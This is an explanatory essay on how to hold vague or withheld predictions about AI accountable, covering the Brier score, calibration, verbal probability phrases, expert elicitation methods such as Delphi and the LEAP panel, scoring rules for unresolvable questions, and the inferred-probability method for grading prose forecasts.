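# Holding Vague or Withheld Predictions About AI Accountable

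## What a forecast needs before it can be scored

Investors, legislators and researchers plan around predictions about artificial intelligence, and many of the best-known predictions come from people who build the technology or campaign against it. In 1950, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau published a method for scoring predictions that is still widely used. It requires an event, a date and a probability. Much of what executives, critics and safety researchers say about AI lacks at least one of these, and they never publish some of what they believe. Anyone who wants to hold them to account has to find another fair way to judge them or persuade them to be clearer.

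Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a typical prediction in January 2025, when he wrote in *Reflections* (2025) that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and materially change what companies produce. An agent is, roughly, an AI system that works through a task of many steps instead of answering a single question. The prediction sounds checkable, and a year later people checked it. Newport, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, concluded that it had not happened, and described an OpenAI agent that spent fourteen minutes failing to pick a value from a drop-down menu. AI Forecast Ledger's public scorecard, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), grades the prediction "Missed". Altman had already reported some success by the middle of 2025, when he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that the year "has seen the arrival of agents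 that can do real cognitive work".

The programmer Simon Willison had predicted the opposite, that agents were not going to happen. In *2025*, a review of the year, Willison (2025) called that prediction "half right". The all-purpose assistant of science fiction had not appeared, but agents had arrived if the term means a language model that does useful work by calling software tools over several steps. Willison found these agents extraordinarily useful, especially for writing code.

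These verdicts rest on much the same facts. Newport also grants that coding agents had become impressive. The judges lacked a shared idea of what "join the workforce" would look like (Altman had put the phrase in quotation marks), how many companies had to change, and by how much. Altman also wrote only that this "may" happen, which would have been true in January even if no agent had gone on to do an hour's work for any company in 2025.

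### The three parts

A forecast that anyone can score has an event with resolution criteria, a deadline and a probability. Resolution criteria are rules, fixed in advance, for what counts as the forecast coming true and by when. Metaculus, a website where people submit probabilities and build up a record, has its question writers check whether a clairvoyant could tell them definitively if the criteria had come true. It credits this test to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask what "decline" meant. Metaculus similarly rejects "When will the United States collapse?" and prefers a question about the country's score in a named report for 2050. In AI forecasts, the ambiguity often comes from the nouns. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide to technical forecasting questions, gives "AGI" (artificial general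 intelligence) as an example of a term with too many meanings.

Operationalising a vague claim means replacing it with specific observable events. Altman's sentence might become "There is a 40% chance that, by 31 December 2025, at least 25 companies in the S&P 500 will have stated in a financial report that AI agents raised their output or cut their costs by 5% or more." This invented version is an imperfect substitute because it depends on what companies choose to report. Another test, such as the share of new software that agents wrote, could give the opposite verdict for the same year, which is a reason to choose the test before the outcome is known.

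### How the score works

Take the stated probability as a number between 0 and 1, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) and square the result. That is the Brier score, and lower is better. A perfect forecast gets 0, total confidence in the wrong outcome gets 1, and a forecast of 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens. For a series of *n* forecasts one takes the average:

B = (1/*n*) × Σ (*pᵢ* − *xᵢ*)²

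where *pᵢ* is each probability and *xᵢ* each outcome. The original version, which Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, set out for weather forecasts, adds up the errors for both "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly double the modern figure.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports having given a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics by December 2027. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, and Todd called the estimate "woefully off". Its score is (0.07 − 1)², or about 0.86, which is close to the worst possible. An estimate of 50% would have scored 0.25. Todd had also published some looser expectations in March 2025, but could say only that about three were on track and "three or four" were too slow.

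One bad score does not show that somebody is a bad forecaster, because events with a 7% chance still happen about one time in fourteen. This is why people also check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of all the events to which someone gives a 70% chance, about 70% should happen. Brier checked the calibration of 85 rain forecasts and found that when forecasters had put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only about half the time, so they should have been less confident. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts. With only 20 forecasts of 70%, the observed frequency could easily be ten percentage points too high or too low by luck.

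Calibration is not enough either. In a smaller example from Brier, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but would not have helped anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. That forecaster would score 0.21 on the modern scale, while the actual forecasts, which partly distinguished the wet occasions from the dry ones, scored better, at a little under 0.10.

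The score squares the error because the plain gap between the forecast and the outcome, known as the linear score, rewards exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster privately believes an event has a 70% chance. The table gives the average score this forecaster should expect from three different public statements.

| Stated probability | Expected linear score | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
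| 70% (the honest figure) | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The best strategy under the linear score is to claim certainty, but under the Brier score it is to state one's true belief, whatever that belief is. If someone believes *q* and states *p*, the expected Brier score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when *p* equals *q*. Jolliffe and Stephenson's *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* calls a score proper if forecasters cannot improve their expected score by stating anything other than their true belief. Brier had the same aim in 1950, because earlier ways of grading the weather service had tempted forecasters into "playing the system". He wanted a score under which anyone who stated only zeros and ones without the skill to justify it was "fooling nobody but himself".

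All of this assumes that there is a number to score.

### What "likely" does to a score

*Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) reports that readers in an early experiment took "likely" to mean anything from 0.3 to 0.8. If someone calls an event likely and it doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.09 on the low reading, which is rather good, and 0.64 on the high reading, which is much worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored. If the event does happen, the low reading scores worse, at 0.49, compared with 0.04 for the high one.

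So whoever chooses the reading afterwards largely determines the score. An author who can say "I only meant 30%" after a miss and "I meant 80%" after a hit never scores worse than 0.09, and a hostile critic with the same freedom never has to give a score better than 0.49. Neither needs to be dishonest, because hindsight bias, the tendency to read or remember a past claim in the light of what later happened, could be enough to change the reading. Lehner and colleagues expect forecasters to misremember their own phrases in this way.

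The worry is older than AI forecasting. In March 1951 American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment for senior officials, which called an invasion of Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who helped to run the office responsible, describes what followed in *Words of Estimative Probability*, a 1964 essay for the CIA. A few days after the estimate was issued, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Kent what odds he had had in mind. Kent recalls answering about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which jolted the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed the wording, and their answers ranged from a 20% chance of an attack to an 80% chance.

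No attack came, so the same sentence gave the colleague at the bottom of the range a Brier score of 0.04, Kent 0.42 and the colleague at the top 0.64. Kent was most shaken that people who had worked hard on the text together had failed to communicate even with each other.

Kent and his colleague Max Foster drew up a chart that tied phrases to odds. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points, "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12, and so on down to "almost certainly not" at 7%. They reserved "possible" and related words such as "may" for things that were neither certain nor impossible and for which the evidence would not support any odds. Altman's "we believe that … we may see" mixes the two categories, since by Kent's rules "we believe" belongs with "probable" and "may" with "possible". Kent would drop the introductory verb when two such expressions occur together, which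 leaves Altman's forecast with only "may" and therefore no odds.

The chart did not catch on. Kent blamed colleagues he called the "poets", who thought that figures gave language a bogus precision and that a writer on such matters could convey only a general idea. He conceded that there were probably as many poets among the readers, who would miss a precise meaning however carefully one put it. There is some evidence that he was right about readers. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the probability phrases meant. Without help, people's ranges overlapped with the official definitions by 32% on average. Printing the official figures in brackets beside the phrase raised this to 66%, while a link to a table of definitions made little difference. In a quiz with more than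 5,000 participants, Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, found that "realistic possibility" produced the widest spread of answers of any phrase tested, even though the British government defines it as 40 to 50%.

### Other ways out

A forecast can be hard to score because its outcome is vague, even if it gives a numerical probability. Lehner and colleagues quote a forecast for 2006 that the crisis over Iran's nuclear programme "likely will result in Tehran eventually backing down". Even if "likely" were replaced with 70%, a scorer would still have to decide whether a negotiated settlement counts as backing down. Elon Musk's AI forecasts have dates but are vague in the same way. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) quotes a guess from April 2024 that AI would "probably" be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025, and another from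 August 2026 that AI will do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, marks the first as false. Someone who thinks the models of late 2025 were already smarter than any one person in the ways that matter could dispute this, and Musk's wording is too vague to settle the disagreement.

Without a deadline, a forecast can go indefinitely without being proven wrong, because the predicted event could still happen later. Kent gives the example of an officer who says of a foreign airfield that "sooner or later they probably will" lengthen the runways.

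A conditional forecast, which applies only if some other event happens first, cannot be scored if that event never happens. Kent noticed that estimators under pressure to answer an impossible question would write that something would probably continue "but only if …. if … and if …", without saying how likely those conditions were. Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* contains a mild example. It claims that with abundant intelligence and energy "(and good governance)", people can in theory have anything else, so a failure to get it could be attributed to bad governance.

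Withholding a forecast is the most complete way to avoid being scored. If a company has an internal estimate of when its models will be able to run its research but never publishes that estimate, outsiders cannot tell whether it was good, or whether anyone made one.

Treating all of this as evasion would be unfair. Kent thought that people hate committing themselves on difficult questions, and writers of political forecasts told Lehner and colleagues that strict clarity would stop them from saying what they meant.

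### Forecasts, goals, promises and warnings

Some statements about the future are not forecasts and should not be graded as forecasts. A forecast expresses what the speaker believes will happen. A goal is what the speaker is trying to bring about, and it can be reasonable to pursue one that has a one-in-five chance of success. When Altman proposes to make superintelligence cheap and widely available, a later failure would not show that he had misjudged the odds, because he gave none. A promise commits the speaker to act. Altman says OpenAI is "committed to continuing to advance our thinking on safety and benefits sharing", and that promise should be judged by whether the company keeps it. These categories overlap when the speaker runs the company. "We may see the first AI agents" was partly a forecast about the world and partly a hint about what OpenAI planned to sell.

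Warnings are harder to score. Hindustan Times' *AI 'doomsday' debate* (2026) reports that a former researcher at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, accused it of rushing to develop technology that "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The event and the deadline are clear enough, but "could" gives no probability. Even a 10% chance would make the warning well worth giving, though nine times in ten it would look like a false alarm. People might also heed the warning and prevent the disaster, and then a forecast of what would happen if nobody changed course would go untested. Kent met a similar problem with low probabilities. A 30% chance of something grave is highly significant, but the correct phrase for it on the chart, "probably not", sounds reassuring. Warnings still need some scrutiny, because somebody who issues one every year with the same confidence is making a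 claim about risk, and that claim can be too high.

There are four main ways to judge people who make predictions like these. The strictest is to demand explicit numbers and dates, and to give little credit to anyone who refuses to provide them. A more forgiving way is to score the words as written, by asking readers what probability the author seems to express and grading that. A third is to look at what people do with their money, careers and companies, and work out what they would have to believe for those actions to make sense. The fourth is to accept that many of these claims, especially conditional forecasts, will never be scored, and to judge the arguments behind them instead.

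## The case for demanding explicit numbers

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts of the cold war disagreed about how it was going and what would come next, which made it hard to say what being an expert meant. As Harford recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), Tetlock collected checkable predictions from a widening range of experts and waited to see whether they came true. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reported that the specialists had done barely better than random guessing.

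The experts had put probabilities on outcomes that someone could later check, such as whether a governing party would keep power. Tetlock went back to those who had been confidently wrong and asked them about their mistakes. Few saw much wrong with their understanding of politics. They gave a few standard excuses, which people could use just as easily for failed predictions about AI (the examples below are invented).

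| Excuse | How it might sound about AI |
|---|---|
| The condition was never met | "I meant if regulators stayed out of the way." |
| An outside shock intervened | "Nobody could have foreseen the chip shortage." |
| Almost right | "The model was two points short of the threshold." |
| Wrong only on timing | "The bubble will burst, just not this year." |
| The right mistake to make | "Better to warn too loudly than too quietly." |
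| Bad luck | "I only said it was 80% likely." |
| Nobody can predict such things | "Technology is always full of surprises." |

Excuses for a missed forecast can be true. Experts who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to hold on to power could say that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 nearly worked, and perhaps it did. But people whose forecasts came true seldom volunteered that they had almost been wrong or had been lucky. If people make allowances only after a miss, their record will make their judgement look better than it is.

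People who gave numbers still made excuses, but the numbers made their errors visible. Saying that something "may" happen avoids this exposure. Tetlock has pointed out that one can confidently forecast that aliens may attack the Earth tomorrow, and the forecast won't be refuted if they don't.

A forecast should therefore earn no credit unless it has a number and a deadline. An author who can choose what "likely" meant after the outcome is known gets a better Brier score than a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 70%. If judges give vague authors the benefit of the doubt, anyone who cares about their record will learn to write vaguely. Leaving out the deadline has much the same effect, because the author can always claim to be wrong only about the timing.

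A vague prediction earns no credit, but this doesn't count against its author, who may have known a great deal. Nobody can tell, including the author, who will never get the chance that Brier's rain forecasters had to discover their overconfidence.

Vague predictions can harm listeners too. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that a CIA plan to overthrow Fidel Castro had a "fair chance" of success. The adviser who wrote the phrase later said it meant about 25%. Kennedy took it as encouragement and approved the Bay of Pigs invasion, which failed.

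### Speakers like words and listeners like numbers

Several experiments have found that people prefer to express probabilities in words but to receive them as numbers. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reviews this work and cites a sample of tweets from the US National Weather Service in which 99.9% of the probabilistic forecasts used words, although weather forecasters have as much practice with percentages as anyone. Words are easier to produce, and many experts doubt that their audience can handle figures. A psychologist suggested in 1982 that speakers may also want their judgements to stay hard to check, which is plausible but not established.

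Mandel and Irwin also ran an experiment with about 1,200 people. Participants first saw NATO's official table, in which "likely" means 60 to 90%, then read a fictional intelligence forecast about whether half of a group of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive. Some read the word, some the range of numbers and some both. They then guessed what probability the analyst meant. People who saw numbers came closer to NATO's meaning, and adding the word to the numbers didn't help further. Wintle and colleagues had found that printing figures beside a phrase helps a good deal. On this evidence, the benefit comes entirely from the figures, and analysts could drop the phrase.

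Giving a number instead of a word can help or hurt a speaker's credibility. In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) asked 258 people to imagine taking advice about a stock. The adviser had said that a large rise was either "unlikely" or had "about a 20% chance". People thought better of the adviser who gave the number if the stock rose, and of the one who said "unlikely" if it didn't. For high probabilities ("likely" against "about a 70% chance"), the format made no difference.

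The likely explanation is that "unlikely" sounds like advice not to buy, while "a 20% chance" sounds slightly like advice to buy. So numbers don't damage a speaker's reputation in general. But an event with a 20% chance fails to happen four times out of five, so people who dismiss a possibility will usually look better afterwards if they said "unlikely". That gives sceptics of fast AI progress, for instance, a small reason to avoid numbers even if they have nothing to hide.

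### How to get a number out of an expert

Elicitation is a structured procedure for getting people to state their beliefs as probabilities. Most careful versions have five steps.

Before forecasters can give a number, somebody has to draft the question. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. One question is what percentage of American ride-hailing trips driverless cars will provide in 2027 and in 2030. It defines how much automation counts as driverless and includes a baseline of about 0.27% at the end of 2024, which the institute calculated by dividing about 36,000 daily driverless rides by 13.6 million daily rides in total. The answer will come from ride-hailing companies' financial reports. If those are missing, the institute will decide with the help of at least three experts from outside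 the panel.

Even this much care does not always work. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues had to discard the survey's question about AI in school lessons because forecasters had read it in opposite ways (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

Next, each expert answers privately, before hearing anybody else. If the most senior person says 10% first, the others will tend to stay near 10%, and ten estimates will give little more information than one. After everyone has answered, the experts exchange reasons, since one may know of a relevant statistic and another may have misread the question. They then revise their estimates, again in private, and somebody combines them.

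How estimates are combined can change the answer a lot. If five experts say 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 90%, the median is 20% and the mean is 31%. The median ignores how extreme the last estimate is, which is reasonable if that expert misunderstood the question but discards useful information if only that expert understood it. Murphy and colleagues also note that averaging the forecasts of a well-calibrated group, the usual way to pool them, produces a forecast that is no longer well calibrated.

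The oldest of the established procedures is the Delphi method, which RAND, an American research organisation, developed in the late 1940s and early 1950s to explore whether experts agreed. A facilitator collects anonymous answers, shares a summary of them and the reasons behind them, and asks again, often several times. The experts never need to meet, so nobody has to contradict a famous colleague. The process is slow, and *The Delphi method*, a textbook chapter, warns that a panel may lose interest. The chapter also describes a quicker variant in which experts talk between rounds, though the loudest person may sway the rest. Delphi has been popular for forecasting AI. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), one review covered 13 Delphi studies of AI's future from the decade to 2024.

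The IDEA protocol, from Australia, is named after its steps: investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Experts look into the question and answer alone, usually giving a lowest and highest plausible value as well as a best guess. They then see each other's anonymous answers, discuss them and answer again. The discussion is meant to clear up misreadings and share evidence. The group isn't asked to agree, which avoids a weakness of Delphi, where people may move towards the middle because they are tired of being the outlier.

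In an adversarial collaboration, people with opposing views work out together which observations would favour one side over the other, and commit to predictions before anyone checks them. They do not average their answers, because if a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and an opponent puts it at 25%, the average of about 12.5% is nobody's opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute has run such a collaboration between people who worry about AI catastrophe and people who do not.

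Adversarial collaboration seems the best of the three methods for holding someone to account, because it can show who made which prediction. Delphi and IDEA protect individuals from embarrassment, which probably makes their answers more honest, but the public then gets a group's number and cannot tell who was wrong. Adversarial collaboration also takes a lot of time and requires two opponents who are willing to commit to specific predictions. Finding such opponents is harder than finding the time.

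Forecasting has benefits even if nobody looks at the score. Harford argues that much of a forecast's value comes from making it, and cites research by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes in which taking part in forecasting tournaments tended to reduce political polarisation.

### What AI experts say when someone asks properly

LEAP is closer to a repeated survey than to a Delphi study. Its first three rounds, in 2025, included 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute also surveys about 1,400 members of the public and 60 "superforecasters", people whose past forecasts were among the most accurate in large tournaments. Experts receive about $2,000 for a full year, and the most accurate can win prizes. Each survey has five or six questions, and in the first three rounds the median expert spent 44 minutes on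 each survey.

For events, panel members give a probability, which the institute scores with the Brier score. For quantities, they usually give three figures, which they think the true value has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. The scoring rule for these figures penalises guessing too high more heavily on the first and guessing too low more heavily on the last, so members can expect their best score when they report the spread they actually believe.

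In the spring of 2026, the panel answered a question about artificial general intelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines this as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening by 2039.

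The same survey asked about a measure from METR, a research group that tests AI on software tasks and records how long those tasks take human experts. At the time, the best system could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% reliability. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with more than seven months of the year left.

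Alexander (2026) complains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters underestimate AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by the end of the year, and AI solved one. In 2025, the median LEAP expert had given a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040. On its own, that forecast now earns a Brier score of 0.16, which looks respectable even though the result came more than a decade earlier than the experts expected. Scoring a forecast for a single distant deadline can make a forecaster look more accurate than they were. The institute also asked about earlier dates, and those answers are a fairer test.

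More recent surveys have concentrated on what AI might do to the world. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The panel also estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. The estimate was 10% if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid and 2% if it is slow. The questions in June and July were about benefits. In the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median forecast of American life expectancy in 2100 was 95 years after rapid progress and 85 after slow progress. The panel expected life satisfaction to change very little in either case.

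Many of these are conditional forecasts, and once 2030 arrives, those for the scenarios that did not happen will drop out.

The survey on risks also shows a drawback that strict criteria can have. The median forecast was a 50% chance that, by 2030, the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute ruled that this did not count, because the models were already out. The ruling was right, since changing the criteria afterwards would defeat their purpose. But someone who had predicted in plain English that a government would soon step in over a dangerous model could feel cheated.

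### Questions that nobody can mark in time

People who forecast a catastrophe by 2100 won't be rewarded for accuracy. One solution is to ask the same people about next year too, and trust the long-range views of those who do best. This works only if people with different long-range views also differ in short-range accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on 38 early questions. Another approach is to have a panel judge the outcome when the forecast comes due, as LEAP will for artificial general intelligence. Two other methods don't require an outcome.

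Reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger, Tetlock and others proposed in 2021, uses two separate groups of skilled forecasters. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median forecast and gets a better score the closer the prediction is. Forecasters cannot see what the other group is doing, but they know its members are capable people with the same task. If someone in one group finds a telling statistic, someone in the other will probably find it too. So the best way to predict the other group's median is to think carefully about the question itself.

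Suppose a member of A believes the chance of a catastrophe is 12% but expects B to settle on 4%. If B does, reporting 12% brings a penalty of (0.12 − 0.04)², or 0.0064, while reporting 4% brings none. The method's main weakness is that it gives this person an incentive to hide a sincere disagreement. The problem is worst when one forecaster knows something the others do not, or when everybody shares the same mistake. It could be serious in AI, where a few people in a few companies have seen unreleased systems.

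The Bayesian truth serum, which the MIT psychologist Dražen Prelec published in 2004, tries to protect minority opinions. Each person gives their own answer and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. An answer earns points if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

information score = ln(actual share ÷ predicted share)

The predicted share is the geometric average of everybody's predictions. People also earn points for predicting the shares accurately.

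Suppose 100 experts are asked whether people in 2150 will think that AI made human life better, a question none of them will live to see answered. Forty say yes and sixty say no. Each expert also predicts what share of the group will say yes. Those who say yes predict 35%, and those who say no predict 20%.

| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | 25.0% | +0.47 |
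| No | 60% | 73.6% | −0.20 |

"Yes" wins despite being the minority view because more people chose it than the group had predicted. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as some evidence of what others think, so each camp predicts a larger share for its own answer than the other camp does. Before the results are in, someone who believes the answer is no expects 80% of the group to say no, and knows that people who say yes will have predicted a smaller share. That person therefore expects "no" to score about +0.04 and "yes" about −0.11, so answering honestly seems better. Honest "no" answers did worse in this case only because more people said yes than the "no" camp expected.

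The truth serum rewards people for honest answers, which may still be wrong, and its incentive works only if people are partly unsure what everyone else thinks. If all 100 experts already know that the split is 40 to 60, both answers score ln(1), which is zero, and nobody has a reason to be honest. This is a real problem for AI because people's opinions about it are constantly surveyed and publicly debated. Most people will also struggle to see why the formula rewards honesty, and an incentive they do not understand may not change what they say. Murphy and colleagues list reciprocal scoring as one candidate for LEAP, but they did not use any such method in the first three rounds.

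### A report that marks its own forecasts

Anyone can publish predictions and grade them later without being invited onto a panel. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following year's edition grades them. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, the report counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. It leaves the wording unchanged after publication and gives a reason for each verdict.

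The State of AI Report is also strict about timing. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. A year later it marked this as a miss, and the grade stood even though chips were at the centre of American export controls by 2022. Its explanation, which could have come from Tetlock, was that a prediction is not a forecast unless it can be wrong by a set date.

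The authors are more lenient with partials, which are predictions that were almost right, such as those that had the right trend but the wrong company or came close to a threshold without crossing it. The overall success rate is 48% if partials earn no credit, 57% if they earn half credit (as in the authors' second figure) and 67% if they earn full credit. The choice matters more than it used to, because five of the ten predictions from 2025 were partials and only two were hits. The authors grade their own predictions, and they advise readers to treat the partials with suspicion.

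The bigger gap is that the predictions have events, thresholds and deadlines but no probabilities, which makes it hard to judge whether getting 33 out of 69 right is good. The authors say a coin flip is the wrong comparison because many of the events were improbable. That is reasonable, and if most observers had given these events a 20% chance, getting nearly half of them right would be impressive. But readers also cannot tell how sure the authors were. If they had been 90% confident in every prediction, their average Brier score, counting partials as misses, would be about 0.43, far worse than the 0.25 they would get by saying 50% each time. Adding a probability to each prediction would show how confident they were, and would take them perhaps an hour a year.

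The report meets Tetlock's requirement for a deadline but not his requirement for a number. It still deserves some credit, because it could be proved wrong far more easily than most commentators could. Tetlock's rule therefore works better for grading predictions by degree than for passing or failing them.

### False precision and empty chairs

Sherman Kent's "poets" objected that numbers make a judgment look more precise than it is, and the objection has some force for AI. In the slow-progress scenario, the median LEAP expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08%, or one in 1,250. No one has the track record to show that they can tell one in 1,250 from one in 500. But a forecaster can give a range, or say "about 1%, and I wouldn't be surprised to change my mind". Either would tell a reader more than "a remote possibility", which hides the uncertainty about the number without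 reducing it.

A more awkward problem is that numbers travel without their questions. Murphy and colleagues at first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The survey had actually asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description when 2030 came. These are different things. Someone who thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't, should answer 21.5%. The institute corrected the wording after critics pointed this out, but it is hard to know which question each expert had in mind. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* makes a related complaint about a later survey, that the institute's short summary lost the nuance of the full report. (Good Judgment is the company that recruits and manages superforecasters.)

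I expect the objection that matters most in practice to be that influential people can decline to give numbers. At the time of the first survey, 18% of the experts on LEAP's original invitation list worked for leading AI companies, but only 8% of those who responded did. The institute can give these respondents more weight in the averages, which raises their share to 16%, but it cannot recover what the people who didn't respond know. Several members also skip certain questions because they have inside information, so some of the best-informed answers are missing even from people who agreed to take part.

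When someone refuses to give a number, the public can now get a forecast from AI. Alexander points out that AI forecasters now match the best humans on ordinary questions and can put a number on almost anything, quickly and cheaply. But they are weak at forecasting AI progress, and their number is no substitute for a chief executive's own. If a chief executive says that a technology may soon transform the economy, we can't tell from an independent estimate of 15% whether the executive thought the probability was 15% or 90%.

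Strict demands for numbers can also penalise the wrong people. Critics can quote Todd's 7% for a major mathematical breakthrough because Todd published it, while dozens of commentators who were just as surprised left nothing to quote. Publishing numbers therefore helps a forecaster's opponents, unless audiences trust people who withhold forecasts less than people whose forecasts were wrong. Under Tetlock's rule, audiences should do this, but investors and journalists show few signs of following it, and Altman can get their attention without a Brier score. A judge has to assess people like him on the statements they have already published.

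## The case for scoring the words as written

Tetlock asked his experts for numbers and did not score what they published in their own words. Yet a minister or an investor will usually see only the published version, which can change minds without containing any numbers. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, had five experienced analysts state their own probabilities for various world events before and after reading American intelligence reports, which described the future mostly in words. The analysts' probabilities moved towards or away from what the report seemed to imply 190 times, and 153 of those moves were towards it. The analysts' initial probabilities had been slightly more accurate than the reports, so it isn't clear that they should have moved towards the reports so often.

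If forecasts like these influence people, somebody should score them, including the ones that Tetlock's rule would exclude. Suppose that when Todd gave a mathematical breakthrough a 7% chance, another commentator had called it "unlikely". If readers take "unlikely" to mean 20%, the commentator deserves a poor Brier score of 0.64, but a judge who scores only numerical forecasts would never record it.

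*Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010) collects intelligence analysts' objections to being scored. Some analysts thought scoring was impossible, because nobody may ever learn what happened, or because a government may read the forecast and prevent the event. Others thought it was undesirable, because a good report helps leaders understand their options, and experienced colleagues can review it without a score. Lehner and colleagues reply that the harder it is to tell whether a forecast was right, the easier it is for its author to believe it was. For example, the experts Tetlock studied later remembered their probabilities as 10 to 15 points closer to the outcome than they had been.

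### How one sentence about Iraq got its score

The inferred probability method, which Lehner and colleagues published in full in 2012, has four steps. One of their examples comes from a January 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on the prospects for stability in Iraq. The estimate stated that the involvement of outside actors, such as neighbouring countries, was "not likely to be a major driver of violence" or of stability, because Iraq's sectarian conflict was self-sustaining.

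First, someone lists every event the document forecasts, staying close to the author's wording even when it is vague. The sentence about outside actors contains two forecasts, one about violence and one about stability. The estimate gave no clear deadline, so the researchers chose July 2009.

Several readers then write down the probability that the document implies for each event, called the inferred probability, regardless of their own beliefs. Three people read all the documents in the study. For the claim that outside actors would not be a major driver of violence, two of them inferred 80% and 85%, averaging 82.5%, and the third gave no answer, which the rules allowed. The 2010 paper lists five readings of this claim, all between 70% and 85%, so the readers understood it in much the same way. If the readings had varied widely, Lehner and colleagues would have taken that as evidence that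 the forecast was largely meaningless.

In the third step, different people judge what happened. These raters see only the bare statement, in the past tense, without the document or the inferred probabilities, and research it independently. The separation matters because "major driver" is at least as vague as "likely", and a rater who knew that the forecast came from an author they disliked could stretch the term until the forecast failed. In this case, one rater judged the statement false, meaning that outside actors had been a major driver of violence, and the other could not say. (The 2010 paper gives "What the heck does 'major driver' really mean?" as an example of a rater's reaction.) The researchers accepted a single definite verdict if nobody contradicted it.

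Finally, they score the forecast as if the author had stated the number. The outcome is 0, so the Brier score is 0.825², or about 0.68. The researchers reported the gap between the forecast and the outcome, 0.83, which they thought easier to understand. For the other half of the sentence, about stability, the readers gave the same probabilities, but a rater judged the statement true, so the same wording received a much better Brier score of 0.03.

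Some statements never get a score. The estimate also described Turkey as determined to eliminate a Kurdish group's safe haven in northern Iraq. The three readers inferred probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70% that Turkey would do so, and the two raters disagreed about whether it had.

### The results from fourteen documents

Lehner and colleagues tested the method on nine documents from the political forecasting company Stratfor, three from the defence publisher Jane's and two National Intelligence Estimates. The documents contained 237 forecast events. The raters settled 187 of them, judging that 115 had happened and 72 had not.

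The readers agreed fairly well. Across the 201 events for which all three gave a probability, their intraclass correlation was 0.70. A correlation of 1 would mean that they always gave the same number, and 0 would mean that their readings of the same event were no more alike than their readings of different events. Some of the disagreement was systematic, with one reader averaging 71% and another 62%. The raters agreed 79% of the time when both gave a definite answer, although two people answering by coin toss would agree half the time.

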